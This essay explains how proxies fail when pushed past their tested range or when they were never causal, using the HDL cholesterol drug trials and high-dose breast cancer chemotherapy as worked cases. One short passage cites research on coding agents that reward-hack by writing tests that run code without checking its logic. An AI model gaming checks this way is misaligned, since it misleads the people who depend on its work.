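# Proxies that fail at extreme values and proxies that never had a causal link to the goal

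## Two ways a proxy can fail

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the outcome they want, called the goal, because the two have been correlated in past data. Schools track test scores because students who score well have usually learned more, and doctors track blood pressure because people with high blood pressure have more strokes. People often then try to change the goal by changing the proxy, such as by coaching students for the test or prescribing a pill to lower blood pressure. A proxy used this way is a lever.

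A proxy can fail through regime breakdown, in which changing the proxy affects the goal over some range, but beyond that range the relation flattens or reverses. Fertilizer makes crops grow, for example, but a farmer who keeps doubling the dose will end up with a smaller harvest. A proxy can also fail through mistaken causal structure, in which it never affected the goal in the way people assumed, and the two were correlated for some other reason. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

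The two failures are harder to tell apart in real cases than in the umbrella and fertilizer examples. In both, someone saw two things rise together, pushed hard on one, and did not get the other. They need different remedies, though. The farmer should use less fertilizer, while the person with the umbrella should abandon that approach entirely.

### Goodhart's law

People usually discuss failing proxies under the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in "Problems of Monetary Management" that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper in the volume from a July 1975 conference in Sydney, and Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) quote the same wording in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*. In a popular shorter version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes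 a target. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi start from that version in *On the strength of goodhart's law* and name causality as a central question in making the law precise.

Goodhart's sentence contains no mechanism, so readers have had to supply one. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, insists that the law concerns real regularities that depend on the institutions of the period the data come from, not spurious correlations. In the paper's example, wedding ring sales in April are followed by weddings in June and, a year or so later, by births, so a government that wanted fewer births might restrict ring sales. Couples would then marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and ring sales would no longer predict weddings or births.

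Steele is right that the correlation between rings and babies is not a fluke, but rings do not cause babies. Couples who plan a life together buy rings and have children, so the plan is a shared cause, meaning a third factor that influences both the proxy and the goal and makes them correlate. The example was meant to show a real regularity, but it is a pretty clear case of mistaken causal structure. A correlation can be real in the sense that it will show up again in next year's data and still be useless to a government that wants to change the birth rate.

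### Observing a value and setting it

The government needs to know what happens under an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, defines an intervention on X with respect to Y as a process that changes X so that any change in Y happens only because X changed. The definition requires that the process account for the whole change in X, affect Y only through X, and not be correlated with other causes of Y. It also requires that the claim under test predict that this change in X will alter Y.

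The condition that the process affects Y only through X is easy to break. Woodward imagines a drug trial in which patients learn that they are in the treatment group, and their hope contributes to their recovery. An effect that reaches the goal without passing through the proxy is an off-target effect. Off-target effects can make a proxy seem to influence the goal when it doesn't, or hide the influence of a proxy that does.

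Suppose that in some region atmospheric pressure is the only cause of both storms and the readings on a certain barometer. The readings then predict storms very well. Woodward suggests letting a random number generator choose a reading, moving the dial there and driving a nail through it to hold it in place, and doing this many times. The readings no longer depend on the pressure, so they no longer predict storms. Someone who had only watched the barometer would have had no evidence that this would happen.

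Common sense suggests that if C causes E, manipulating C in the right way should change E, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies this idea to optimization. Suppose a measurable proxy M was positively correlated with V, the thing people value, in past outcomes. If someone now searches all the available policies for the one with the highest expected M, that policy need not also have the highest expected V, because expected V depends on what the policy would bring about, and the correlation came from data in which nobody was following it. The paper concludes that proxies do not always turn harmful when optimized, but that a proxy needs to be validated under the interventions it will guide.

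### Woodward's spring

A relation is invariant if it keeps its form when an intervention sets its cause. Woodward's main point is that invariance comes in degrees. The link between barometer and storms breaks under any intervention on the dial, so it falls below the threshold for counting as causal. Relations above the threshold can hold over a wide or narrow range of interventions. Hitchcock and Woodward also describe a threshold with a continuum above it in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*.

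At ordinary extensions, a spring obeys Hooke's law, F = −kX, where X is how far the spring is stretched, F is the force with which it pulls back, and k is a constant for that spring. Stretching it twice as far makes it pull back twice as hard. The stretching causes the force, but the law still breaks down at large extensions. So a relation's failure at extreme values is poor evidence that it was never causal, and the fact that it holds at ordinary values is also poor evidence that it will keep holding at extreme ones.

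The law can also fail at extensions where it used to hold. F = −kX no longer describes a spring that has been heated to a high temperature or cut with shears, even if nobody has stretched it far. Woodward therefore separates invariance across values of the cause from invariance across background conditions, which are circumstances other than the cause's own value, such as the spring's temperature or a patient's age or other treatments. If background conditions change, a proxy can fail even within its tested range, meaning the values of the proxy for which there are data.

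Hooke's law fails even at a small extension if someone stretches the spring in a way that bends it out of shape. How someone changes a proxy matters too. Two drugs could raise the same substance in the blood by the same amount and have quite different effects on the patient.

Woodward borrows another example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo. On a flat, dry road, a driver could work out a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. That relation would no longer hold on a hill, in a headwind, with different fuel, or if someone stamped on the pedal hard enough to destroy it. Drivers can still use the relation without knowing exactly where it stops holding, as long as they know that today's road and pedal position are within its limits.

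Stability across background conditions does much less to show that a relation is causal. Woodward notes that even accidental patterns hold under many background changes, and the barometer still predicts storms under most of them. A correlation that researchers find in forty countries may likewise not be causal. The spring and the barometer differ in whether the effect changes when someone sets the supposed cause.

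Cartwright, another philosopher, criticizes this account of causation. She says its supporters mostly assume that invariance under intervention is the hallmark of a causal law, or argue for it from examples, and that they define the key notions loosely. That may well be a problem for a general theory of causation, but judging whether a proxy works as a lever doesn't require such a theory. A proxy is no good as a lever if its relation to the goal vanishes whenever someone sets the proxy.

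### Extremal and causal Goodhart

Writers on AI use different terms for these failures. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and they distinguish four kinds. In regressional Goodhart, selecting the highest scorers also selects for luck. In adversarial Goodhart, other people pursuing their own aims make the proxy unreliable. Extremal and causal Goodhart roughly correspond to regime breakdown and mistaken causal structure, respectively.

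Extremal Goodhart occurs because situations with an extreme value of the proxy may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people observed the relation. Manheim and Garrabrant split it in two. In model insufficiency, someone has fitted a simple model to limited data, and the model is about right there. They write this as

M = G(s) + G′(s)

where s is the state of the world, M is the proxy and G(s) is the true goal. G′(s) is best read as the error that the simplification leaves behind, and not as a derivative. The error is small where the data came from and larger elsewhere. For example, an analyst might fit a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are tiny in the observed region, and then select for high values of M until those terms are no longer tiny. The true relation was the same all along, and the model was too simple for it.

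In a change of regime, the relation itself is different in different regions:

G = M + x, where M ≤ a
G = M + y, where M > a

Here even someone who had learned the relation perfectly below a would be wrong above it. Wind speed, for instance, varies with height differently inside the atmospheric boundary layer than above it. If x and y are constants, the formula gives only a jump at a, after which proxy and goal keep rising together. For the relation to reverse, y has to fall faster than M rises. The distinction matters for prevention because better curve-fitting might catch model insufficiency from existing data, but nobody can learn what happens above a from data below it, however much they have.

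Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on the system instead of selecting from what is already there. The clearest version in Manheim and Garrabrant is metric manipulation, as when a teacher changes the grades but the students have learned no more. In another version, the intervention changes a variable on the path from goal to proxy, so the proxy can rise while the goal stays the same. A third version involves a shared cause. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on two different tests may both rise, but the correlation between them will probably fall.

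At this point the two vocabularies come apart. Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal Goodhart requires no mistaken belief. Their example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. But the first windmills did produce power, and the later ones added less and less, which makes this a regime breakdown. They also describe a regulator who thinks the metric drives the goal when in fact some X drives both:

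Metric ~ normal(X, σ²ₘ)
Goal ~ normal(X, σ²g)

This is the same mistaken belief as in the barometer example, but they do not count it as causal Goodhart when the regulator only selects cases. That is consistent, because selecting cases with a high metric still tends to find cases with a high X. "Causal Goodhart" therefore does not cover every mistake about causal structure.

More recent usage is simpler. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which deals with AI agents that write code and game the checks on that code, calls a failure extremal when optimizing past some threshold makes things worse. It calls a failure causal when the proxy and the objective share a cause and optimizing the proxy leaves that cause unchanged. Its extremal example is an instruction to maximize test coverage, which leads to tests that run lines of code without checking their logic. Its causal example is an instruction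 to add unit tests, which a language model follows by writing tests that pass, without the careful development that used to make tests a sign of good code.

These definitions are good, but the examples show that they are hard to apply. An agent that writes empty tests does much the same thing in both examples. To tell which definition fits, someone would have to find out whether the first few tests had improved the code.

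A post by Mateusz from the research group Convergence Analysis has the tidiest classification of these failures. It uses causal diagrams, which have a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Each diagram has three parts to get right: structure (the nodes and arrows), function (how a variable's value depends on the variables with arrows into it), and randomness (the distribution of whatever the diagram leaves unexplained). The structure has to be right first, because there is no function to learn for an arrow that does not exist. Mateusz classifies causal Goodhart as an error about structure and extremal Goodhart as a special case of an error about function. Mistaken causal structure therefore means that an arrow is wrong, while regime breakdown means that the function is wrong even though the arrow is correct. Either kind of error can be present from the start,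 arise because the world has changed since the data were collected, or result from the intervention itself.

Mateusz also holds that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding causal relationships. This seems to contradict the windmill example, but most of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Manheim and Garrabrant count any collapse of the statistical relationship. Mateusz also requires that the result fall short of expectations and that the person see afterwards that a different intervention would have been better. A builder who knows that windmills slow the wind, and plans for it, will see the old relationship collapse without being disappointed. Mateusz's standard is more useful here because disappointment is what matters to someone deciding whether to intervene.

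### Two worlds with the same data

A small invented example shows the difference exactly. It has a proxy X and a goal G, each scaled to have an average of about 0 and a variance of about 1.

In World A, the proxy X causes the goal G. X follows a standard normal distribution. Up to X = 3, G equals 0.5X plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 0.75. Above 3, the slope changes to −1, so each further unit of X lowers G by one unit.

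In World B, a shared cause Z drives both X and G, and X has no effect on G. For example, Z could be standard normal, with X = √0.5 · Z plus noise and G = √0.5 · Z plus separate noise, where both noises are normal with a variance of 0.5. X and G then each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5.

Suppose an analyst has data from one of these worlds but does not know which. No statistical method can distinguish the worlds using only cases with X below 3, because the distributions there match exactly. X follows the same bell curve in both, and among cases with any given X below 3, G averages 0.5X with a variance of 0.75. This happens in World A because X raises G, and in World B because a high X is a sign of a high Z. Cases above 3 would help, but a standard normal variable exceeds 3 only about 0.135% of the time, so the chance that 200 observations include no such case is about 76%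 (0.99865 to the power of 200).

The analyst fits the line G = 0.5X, which describes the data well, and someone sets X to 6, expecting G to average 3. In World A, G rises to 1.5 at X = 3 and then falls by 3, to −1.5. In World B, G stays at its average of 0. Both results are far short of 3, and the result is worse in World A, even though X affects G there.

If we set X to 1, G rises to 0.5 on average in World A, as the line predicts, but stays at 0 in World B.

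| Average value of G | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Among cases observed at X = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After someone sets X to 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Among cases observed at X = 6 | −1.5 | 3 |
| After someone sets X to 6 | −1.5 | 0 |

In World A, a given value of X goes with the same G whether someone observes it or sets it, and the only mistake was to extend the line past the bend. In World B, the line is correct for observed cases, even at 6, where they would be rare, but wrong for nearly every value that someone sets. Selection is therefore harmless in World B. An employer who hires people with a high X will get people with a high G, but training staff to have a higher X will not raise their G.

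Demski and Garrabrant suggest that, as optimization gets stronger, causal failures tend to appear before extremal ones, and that an extremal failure may be invisible under weak optimization. The two worlds fit this pattern. In World B, the proxy fails at the first small push. In World A, it works up to X = 3, the best available setting, and even X = 4 leaves G at 0.5, which is better than doing nothing. A small push is therefore a natural way to tell the worlds apart, but the noise is large relative to an effect of 0.5, so a convincing test would need many cases.

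A proxy's correlation with the goal can also be only partly causal. Suppose X's effect on G accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5 slope and a shared cause accounts for the rest. Setting X to 1 would then raise G by 0.2 rather than the forecast 0.5, and the effect could still change at values of X more extreme than any yet observed.

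## Raising HDL cholesterol: a link that was not there

Cholesterol travels through the blood in small particles of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry it into artery walls, where it builds up into the plaques that cause most heart attacks. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles can collect cholesterol from artery walls and return it to the liver, which disposes of it. A blood test for HDL cholesterol measures how much cholesterol the HDL particles hold, in milligrams per deciliter of blood (mg/dL).

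For decades, raising HDL looked like a good way to prevent heart attacks. In cohort studies, which follow large groups of people and record who falls ill, people with higher HDL had fewer heart attacks, and HDL's role in carrying cholesterol back to the liver gave a reason to expect a benefit. Boden, Probstfield and colleagues (2011), in *Niacin in Patients with Low HDL Cholesterol Levels Receiving Intensive Statin Therapy*, call the association strong and independent of LDL. They cite an analysis of patients whose LDL was already below 70 mg/dL on statins, the standard LDL-lowering drugs. Over five years, the fifth of these patients with the highest HDL had 25% fewer cardiovascular events than the fifth with the lowest.

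Some older drug trials also suggested that raising HDL helps. Patients who took niacin (a vitamin, given in large doses) or gemfibrozil had fewer cardiovascular events, and both drugs raise HDL. But both also lower triglycerides, another blood fat, so nobody could tell which change had helped.

The genetic evidence of the time had a similar problem. It concerned CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL and similar particles in exchange for triglycerides. *Obicetrapib*, a review of drugs that block CETP, traces the idea of blocking it to the 1990 discovery that people born without working CETP have very high HDL, and to signs that they have less heart disease. However, *Unravelling HDL* notes that the common gene variants that weaken CETP lower LDL as well as raising HDL.

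### Torcetrapib and the off-target excuse

Torcetrapib was the first CETP blocker to reach a large trial, ILLUMINATE. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, randomly assigned 15,067 patients to a statin alone or a statin plus torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL was up 72% and LDL was down 25%. Both changes were in the desired direction, but patients on the drug had 25% more cardiovascular events and a 58% higher death rate, and the trial ended early.

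This looks like a decisive refutation of HDL as a lever, but it wasn't one. Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, lowered potassium, and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. It therefore broke Woodward's condition that an intervention should affect the outcome only through the variable under test. The drug's effect on heart attacks was a sum:

total effect = effect through HDL + off-target effects

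A trial measures only the total. If the off-target harm was large enough, raising HDL could have prevented many heart attacks and the patients would still have done worse. The LDL reduction also counts as off-target here, because it doesn't pass through HDL, and it should have helped. (Pharmacologists usually keep the term for effects that do not come from blocking CETP.)

There was good evidence that the harm came from this particular molecule. Torcetrapib also raises blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP to block, according to *High-Density Lipoprotein*. It was less clear that blood pressure explained the deaths. Patients whose pressure rose more died less often than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). Barter and colleagues did find more deaths among treated patients with larger falls in potassium,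 which fits the aldosterone explanation better. Both comparisons are observational, so neither settles the cause, and Barter and colleagues said they could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself.

In 2007 it was still reasonable to think that raising HDL would prevent heart disease and that torcetrapib had failed because of its side effects. Testing this required raising HDL by other means, with different side effects.

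### The drugs that came after

In the AIM-HIGH trial, Boden and colleagues tested niacin in 3,414 heart patients with low HDL. All took a statin, and doctors adjusted the treatment to keep LDL between 40 and 80 mg/dL in both groups, so that LDL would differ as little as possible. After two years, median HDL had risen from 35 to 42 mg/dL on niacin and to 38 on placebo. In the niacin group, 282 patients had cardiovascular events, compared with 274 in the slightly smaller placebo group.

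A 4 mg/dL difference in HDL is small. The HPS2-THRIVE Collaborative Group (2014) ran a much larger niacin trial, with 25,673 patients, in which treated patients had HDL 6 mg/dL higher and LDL 10 mg/dL lower than the others. Major vascular events occurred in 13.2% of treated patients and 13.7% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Niacin has side effects, including higher blood sugar, and *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* speculates that some off-target effect cancelled its benefits, the same kind of excuse made for torcetrapib.

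Dalcetrapib gave a cleaner test. It is a weaker CETP blocker that raises HDL by 31–40% without changing LDL, according to *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies*. This is about as close as medicine has come to changing HDL alone, the equivalent of moving the dial on Woodward's barometer. *Effects of dalcetrapib in patients with a recent acute coronary syndrome* (Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues, 2012) reports the dal-OUTCOMES trial, which gave the drug or a placebo to 15,871 patients who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency. The event rate was 4% higher on dalcetrapib than on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant.

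The American College of Cardiology's *A Study of Dalcetrapib in Patients Hospitalized for an Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2013) noted that dalcetrapib also raised blood pressure and a marker of inflammation, and that the whole class of drugs might do so. But dalcetrapib raised blood pressure by only 0.6 mm Hg, about a ninth as much as torcetrapib did, which is far too little to hide a large benefit.

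Evacetrapib and anacetrapib are stronger HDL-raising drugs. In the ACCELERATE trial, Lincoff and colleagues (2017) gave evacetrapib or placebo to 12,092 high-risk patients. In the evacetrapib group, HDL more than doubled, to 104 mg/dL, and LDL fell by 31%, but 12.9% of patients had a cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8% on placebo.

The REVEAL Collaborative Group (2017) followed 30,449 patients for about four years and found that anacetrapib did reduce major coronary events. HDL again roughly doubled, and 10.8% of treated patients had an event, compared with 11.8% on placebo, a relative reduction of 9%. Some reviews, including *Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond*, wrongly count anacetrapib among the drugs that had no effect on outcomes.

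Anacetrapib's benefit probably did not come from raising HDL. In *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026), the cardiologist Kausik Ray gives the usual rule that lowering LDL by 38 mg/dL cuts events by 22%. Anacetrapib lowered non-HDL cholesterol, which is LDL plus the cholesterol in similar harmful particles, by 17 mg/dL. By Ray's rule, that should cut events by about 11%. The drug's whole benefit was no larger than this, which leaves none to attribute to HDL.

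### Genes that raise HDL and little else

When a drug raises HDL but doesn't prevent heart attacks, its side effects could be to blame. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight et al., 2012) tested the effect of raised HDL without a drug, using Mendelian randomization, which treats inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment. Parents pass on one version of a gene or another more or less at random, so people who inherit a version that raises HDL should otherwise resemble people who don't.

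The method needs a gene variant that could affect heart attacks only through HDL. CETP variants are unsuitable because they also change LDL. Voight and colleagues chose a variant of the LIPG gene whose carriers have about 5.4 mg/dL more HDL but similar levels of other fats and other risk factors. Based on the cohort studies, carriers should have had 13% lower odds of a heart attack. Among 20,913 people who had had heart attacks and 95,407 who had not, carriers' odds were only 1% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% lower to 11% higher.

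Voight and colleagues also combined 14 common variants that affect HDL but not other blood fats into a score. In the cohort data, people whose HDL was one standard deviation higher had 38% lower odds of a heart attack. When the same difference in HDL came from the score, the odds were 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 32% lower to 26% higher. They confirmed that the method can detect a real cause by repeating it for LDL, where inherited differences predicted heart attacks even more strongly than the cohort data did.

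Both HDL intervals only just exclude the benefit that the cohort studies implied. They are consistent with a small benefit, so they don't show that HDL has no effect.

We can judge the drug trials by using the 13% figure to predict the number of events from a rise in HDL. The predictions in the table multiply the event rate by 0.87 for every 5.4 mg/dL rise, on the assumption that the cohort association is entirely causal and keeps the same form. A ratio of 1 means the drug made no difference to the event rate.

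| Drug and trial | HDL rise over control (mg/dL) | Predicted event ratio | Observed ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE | about 34 | 0.42 | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| Niacin, AIM-HIGH | 4 | 0.90 | 1.02 (0.87–1.21) |
| Dalcetrapib, dal-OUTCOMES | about 12 | 0.73 | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| Niacin, HPS2-THRIVE | 6 | 0.86 | 0.96 (0.90–1.03) |
| Evacetrapib, ACCELERATE | about 58 | 0.22 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
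| Anacetrapib, REVEAL | 43 | 0.33 | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

The predictions are rough because they concern heart attacks, while most of the trials also counted strokes or other events, and because the largest HDL increases go far beyond what the 13% figure can support. But the predictions help to show which trials matter. AIM-HIGH is weaker evidence than it seems, because its interval includes the predicted 0.90. The trial was too small to detect the predicted effect of a 4 mg/dL rise. Dal-OUTCOMES is much stronger evidence, since HDL rose three times as much and its interval is far from the prediction.

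The table also shows that, for the cohort prediction to be right, torcetrapib's off-target effects would have had to triple the event rate (1.25 divided by 0.42). *High-Density Lipoprotein* makes a similar argument, although it adds percentages that it should multiply. A rise of 5.4 mm Hg in blood pressure would not come close to tripling the rate. Off-target effects could still have masked a smaller benefit from HDL in ILLUMINATE, but a benefit as large as the cohorts predicted was already unlikely.

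After the later trials, the claim that raising HDL cholesterol prevents heart disease could hold only if each drug also had a hidden harm large enough to roughly cancel the benefit. Niacin doesn't work by blocking CETP, dalcetrapib barely changed blood pressure, and drug side effects can't explain the result for carriers of the LIPG variant, who took no drug. It is much simpler to suppose that raising HDL had little benefit.

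### Was the HDL too high?

Very high HDL seems to be dangerous. Madsen, Varbo and Nordestgaard (2017) followed more than 116,000 people in Copenhagen and found a U-shaped curve between HDL and mortality. Among men, mortality was lowest at an HDL of about 73 mg/dL and about twice as high at 116 mg/dL or above. Women showed a similar pattern at higher HDL levels. This suggests a rival explanation, that HDL is a proxy that fails at extreme values. Perhaps it does protect people up to a point, and the drugs pushed it past that point.

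This could partly explain the result for evacetrapib, which raised average HDL to 104. It doesn't explain the trials that raised HDL moderately. Niacin took patients from 35 to 42, and dalcetrapib took them from about 42 to between 55 and 59. These patients started on the part of the curve where higher HDL goes with fewer deaths, and on average they stayed there. If higher HDL caused the lower risk, they should have had fewer events. Carriers of the LIPG variant had a similarly modest increase for life, and they didn't have noticeably fewer heart attacks either.

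If the relation broke down at a lower HDL level, such as 40 mg/dL, the breakdown would cover most of the range in which the cohorts found a benefit, and that benefit would still need another explanation.

Overshoot also doesn't easily explain the anacetrapib result. Average HDL in REVEAL rose from about 40 to the low 80s, so most of the increase happened below the low point of the men's curve. For overshoot to explain the result, the last 10 mg/dL or so would have had to cancel nearly all the benefit of the first 33. The upturn in the Copenhagen data is also only an observed association. Heavy drinking and some rare mutations raise HDL, for example, so HDL may not be the cause of either the deaths at very high levels or the better health at moderately high ones.

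A mistaken causal model is the better explanation, since low HDL and heart disease have plausible shared causes. Smoking, obesity, inactivity and diabetes all lower HDL and all damage the heart in other ways. Triglycerides probably matter too. When the blood contains many triglyceride-rich particles, CETP exchanges more of their triglyceride for HDL's cholesterol, which leaves less cholesterol in HDL. Those particles also carry cholesterol of their own, and Ray says that human genetics supports them as a cause of heart disease. Low HDL is then partly a marker of how many of these particles have been in the blood, rather than a cause of the disease.

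The trials tested the amount of cholesterol in HDL, not the speed at which HDL removes cholesterol from arteries. Blocking CETP raises the amount by stopping cholesterol from leaving HDL particles, so the amount can rise even if the particles collect no more from artery walls. A drug that sped up the removal might still help, but it would need its own trials.

### Obicetrapib: the same kind of drug with a new target

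CETP blockers are being tested again, this time to lower LDL. *Safety and Efficacy of Obicetrapib in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* (2025) reports the BROADWAY trial, in which 2,530 patients received obicetrapib or placebo for a year. All were already on as much lipid-lowering treatment as they could tolerate. The main outcome was the percentage change in LDL after 84 days, which was 32.6 percentage points lower with obicetrapib than with placebo.

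*Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025) pools BROADWAY with a smaller trial, for a total of 2,884 patients. The drug raised HDL by 140%, from a median of 48 to roughly 116 mg/dL, a level at which men in Copenhagen died at twice the rate of the group with the lowest mortality. Cardiovascular events were 23% less common on the drug, but the confidence interval runs from 46% fewer to 11% more, so the difference may be chance. The analysis also reports a 40% reduction in events in the second six months, with a confidence interval that just excludes no effect. This is encouraging because lower LDL takes time to reduce events, but a result from one half of a short study could easily arise by chance.

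If the 23% is real, the fall in LDL can account for most of it. Obicetrapib lowered LDL by 30 mg/dL more than placebo did, and Ray's rule predicts about 18% fewer events from a difference of that size. The cohort slope for HDL would predict more than 80% fewer, which is far outside the interval. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), the company developing the drug, reports a mediation analysis, a method that divides a treatment's effect among the things the treatment changed. It attributes 84.5% of the benefit to falls in LDL and in lipoprotein(a), a related particle, and most of that to LDL.

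That number is uncertain because it divides up a benefit that hasn't been firmly established, and because it is hard to assign credit when one drug changes several blood fats at once. In the pooled analysis, the association with event rate had a smaller p-value for the HDL level patients reached than for LDL. This doesn't show that raising HDL helps, because it is the same kind of observed association that misled people in the first place.

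The LDL account does not easily explain the ACCELERATE result. Patients on evacetrapib had LDL about 29 mg/dL lower than patients on placebo, so Ray's rule predicts about 17% fewer events, but there was no reduction. The trial lasted only a little over two years, and the number of harmful particles seems to have fallen by much less than LDL cholesterol did. Both are reasonable explanations because they would reduce the expected benefit, but people proposed them after seeing the result.

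Regulators have accepted obicetrapib as an LDL drug. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation)* (2026) lists its benefit as lowering LDL cholesterol and does not mention HDL. It also lists high blood pressure among the most common side effects, which is a slight concern because torcetrapib raised blood pressure. However, adverse events in BROADWAY were about as common on placebo. The European Commission approved the drug in September 2026 and requires the final results of its outcomes trial, PREVAIL, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026).

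PREVAIL has more than 9,500 patients and hasn't reported yet. NewAmsterdam planned an interim analysis for the last quarter of 2026 and expects the result in the first quarter of 2027. If the trial doesn't stop then, Barchart reports, the company expects it to finish by the end of 2027. If LDL falls as much as it did in the earlier trials, the LDL account predicts a reduction in events of around 18%, so a result of that size would not be evidence that raising HDL helps. Only a much larger reduction would be a reason to reconsider HDL.

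## High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer: a real effect that stopped growing

Unlike changing HDL cholesterol, changing the dose of chemotherapy affects patients' outcomes. Many women receive adjuvant chemotherapy after surgery for breast cancer to kill cancer cells that have already spread undetected. Randomized trials showed that women who get too little of it die sooner. Doses several times the usual size did not save many more lives, although many oncologists in the 1980s and 1990s expected them to.

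### Low doses cost lives

Cancer and Leukemia Group B (CALGB), an American hospital network that runs cancer trials, tested dose directly in a trial called CALGB 8541. All the women received the same three drugs, but on different schedules. One group had four cycles with 60 mg of doxorubicin per square meter of body surface (mg/m²) in each. A second group had six cycles at 40 mg/m², and a third had four cycles at 30 mg/m². The doses of the other two drugs changed in proportion.

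Women in the third group relapsed and died sooner than women in the other two, according to *Impact of a reduced dose intensity of adjuvant anthracycline based chemotherapy*. Schedules were assigned at random, so a shared cause can't easily explain the gap. A French trial that halved the dose of epirubicin, a similar drug, had the same result.

The first two groups received the same total amount of doxorubicin, 240 mg/m², but the second group received it over a period 50% longer. Relias Media's *Adjuvant Therapy of Breast Cancer* reports no significant difference between them. So dose clearly mattered at the low end of the range, but cutting the rate by a third without reducing the total did little harm.

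### Why oncologists expected more from higher doses

Part of the case for high doses came from cell cultures, where alkylating agents, drugs that damage DNA, tend to kill a constant fraction of the remaining cells with each added unit of dose. If one dose kills 90% of the cells, twice that dose kills 99%, and five times that dose leaves one cell in 100,000. If this pattern held in patients, a large enough dose might cure them.

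The oncologist William Hryniuk and co-workers added evidence from patients by calculating the dose intensity, or amount of drug given per week, in published trials. Trials with a higher dose intensity had better results, both in metastatic breast cancer, which has spread to other organs, and in adjuvant treatment. In the adjuvant trials, the correlation between dose intensity and three-year relapse-free survival was very unlikely to be chance (P < 0.00001). But these comparisons were between trials with different patients and doctors, and they covered only doses that patients could take without special support.

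The main obstacle to higher doses was that chemotherapy destroys the cells in bone marrow that make blood. Doctors got around this by collecting some of a patient's blood-forming stem cells before treatment and returning them afterwards. With this stem-cell rescue, or autologous transplant, they could give 6,000 mg/m² of cyclophosphamide, an alkylating agent, over four days, which is ten times the amount in a typical adjuvant cycle.

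The first results, from studies without randomized control groups, looked very good. The oncology site CancerNetwork reported that 32% of 640 transplant patients with metastatic disease were alive without progression after three years. Among women with high-risk cancer that had not yet spread to other organs, the figure was 60–65% after four years. Transplants for breast cancer in North America increased six-fold between 1989 and 1995 (Berry, Ueno and colleagues, 2011, *High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer*).

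### Trials above the old range

CALGB 9344 tested doxorubicin doses starting from the highest used in CALGB 8541. *Improved outcomes from adding sequential paclitaxel but not from escalating doxorubicin dose* (Henderson, Berry and colleagues, 2003) reports the results for 3,121 women whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. Each woman received doxorubicin at 60, 75 or 90 mg/m², with a fixed dose of cyclophosphamide, for four cycles. After five years, 69%, 66% and 67% respectively were alive and free of disease.

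By a rough calculation from the group sizes, the trial was large enough to rule out a gain of more than about 2 percentage points from raising the doxorubicin dose by half. The trial also tested another drug, paclitaxel, which half the women went on to receive. Five-year disease-free survival was 70% with paclitaxel and 65% without it, so the trial could detect a useful treatment in these patients, yet it found no benefit from extra doxorubicin. Raising cyclophosphamide above its standard dose also failed to help in another large trial, NSABP B-22.

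These increases were modest, and the hopes for transplants rested on much larger ones. Stadtmauer, O'Neill and colleagues (2000), in *Conventional-dose chemotherapy compared with high-dose chemotherapy plus autologous hematopoietic stem-cell transplantation*, tested transplants in women with metastatic breast cancer. They first gave all patients ordinary chemotherapy, then randomized those whose tumors had shrunk or disappeared. They assigned 110 women to one course of three drugs at very high doses with a transplant, and 89 to up to 24 cycles at conventional doses. After three years, 32% of the transplant group and 38% of the conventional group were alive, a difference that chance could easily explain. The median time before the disease progressed was 9.6 months in the transplant group and 9.0 months in the conventional group.

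Supporters of transplants objected that the trial was too small. CancerNetwork's *In Some Breast Cancer Studies, HDC Better Than Standard Dose* puts the trial's chance of detecting a 20% difference in outcome at 20%. The objection was fair, and Berry and colleagues answered it by pooling the individual records of 866 women from six randomized trials in metastatic disease. The pooled data had an 86% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in the risk of death.

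Median survival was 2.16 years with high doses and 2.02 years without, a difference of about seven weeks. The hazard ratio for death, which compares the death rates in the two groups, was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.02. High doses delayed progression from a median of 8.3 months to 11.0. Berry and colleagues scored each regimen by its dose intensity and found a slightly lower death rate at higher scores (P = 0.046). They concluded that any survival benefit was small.

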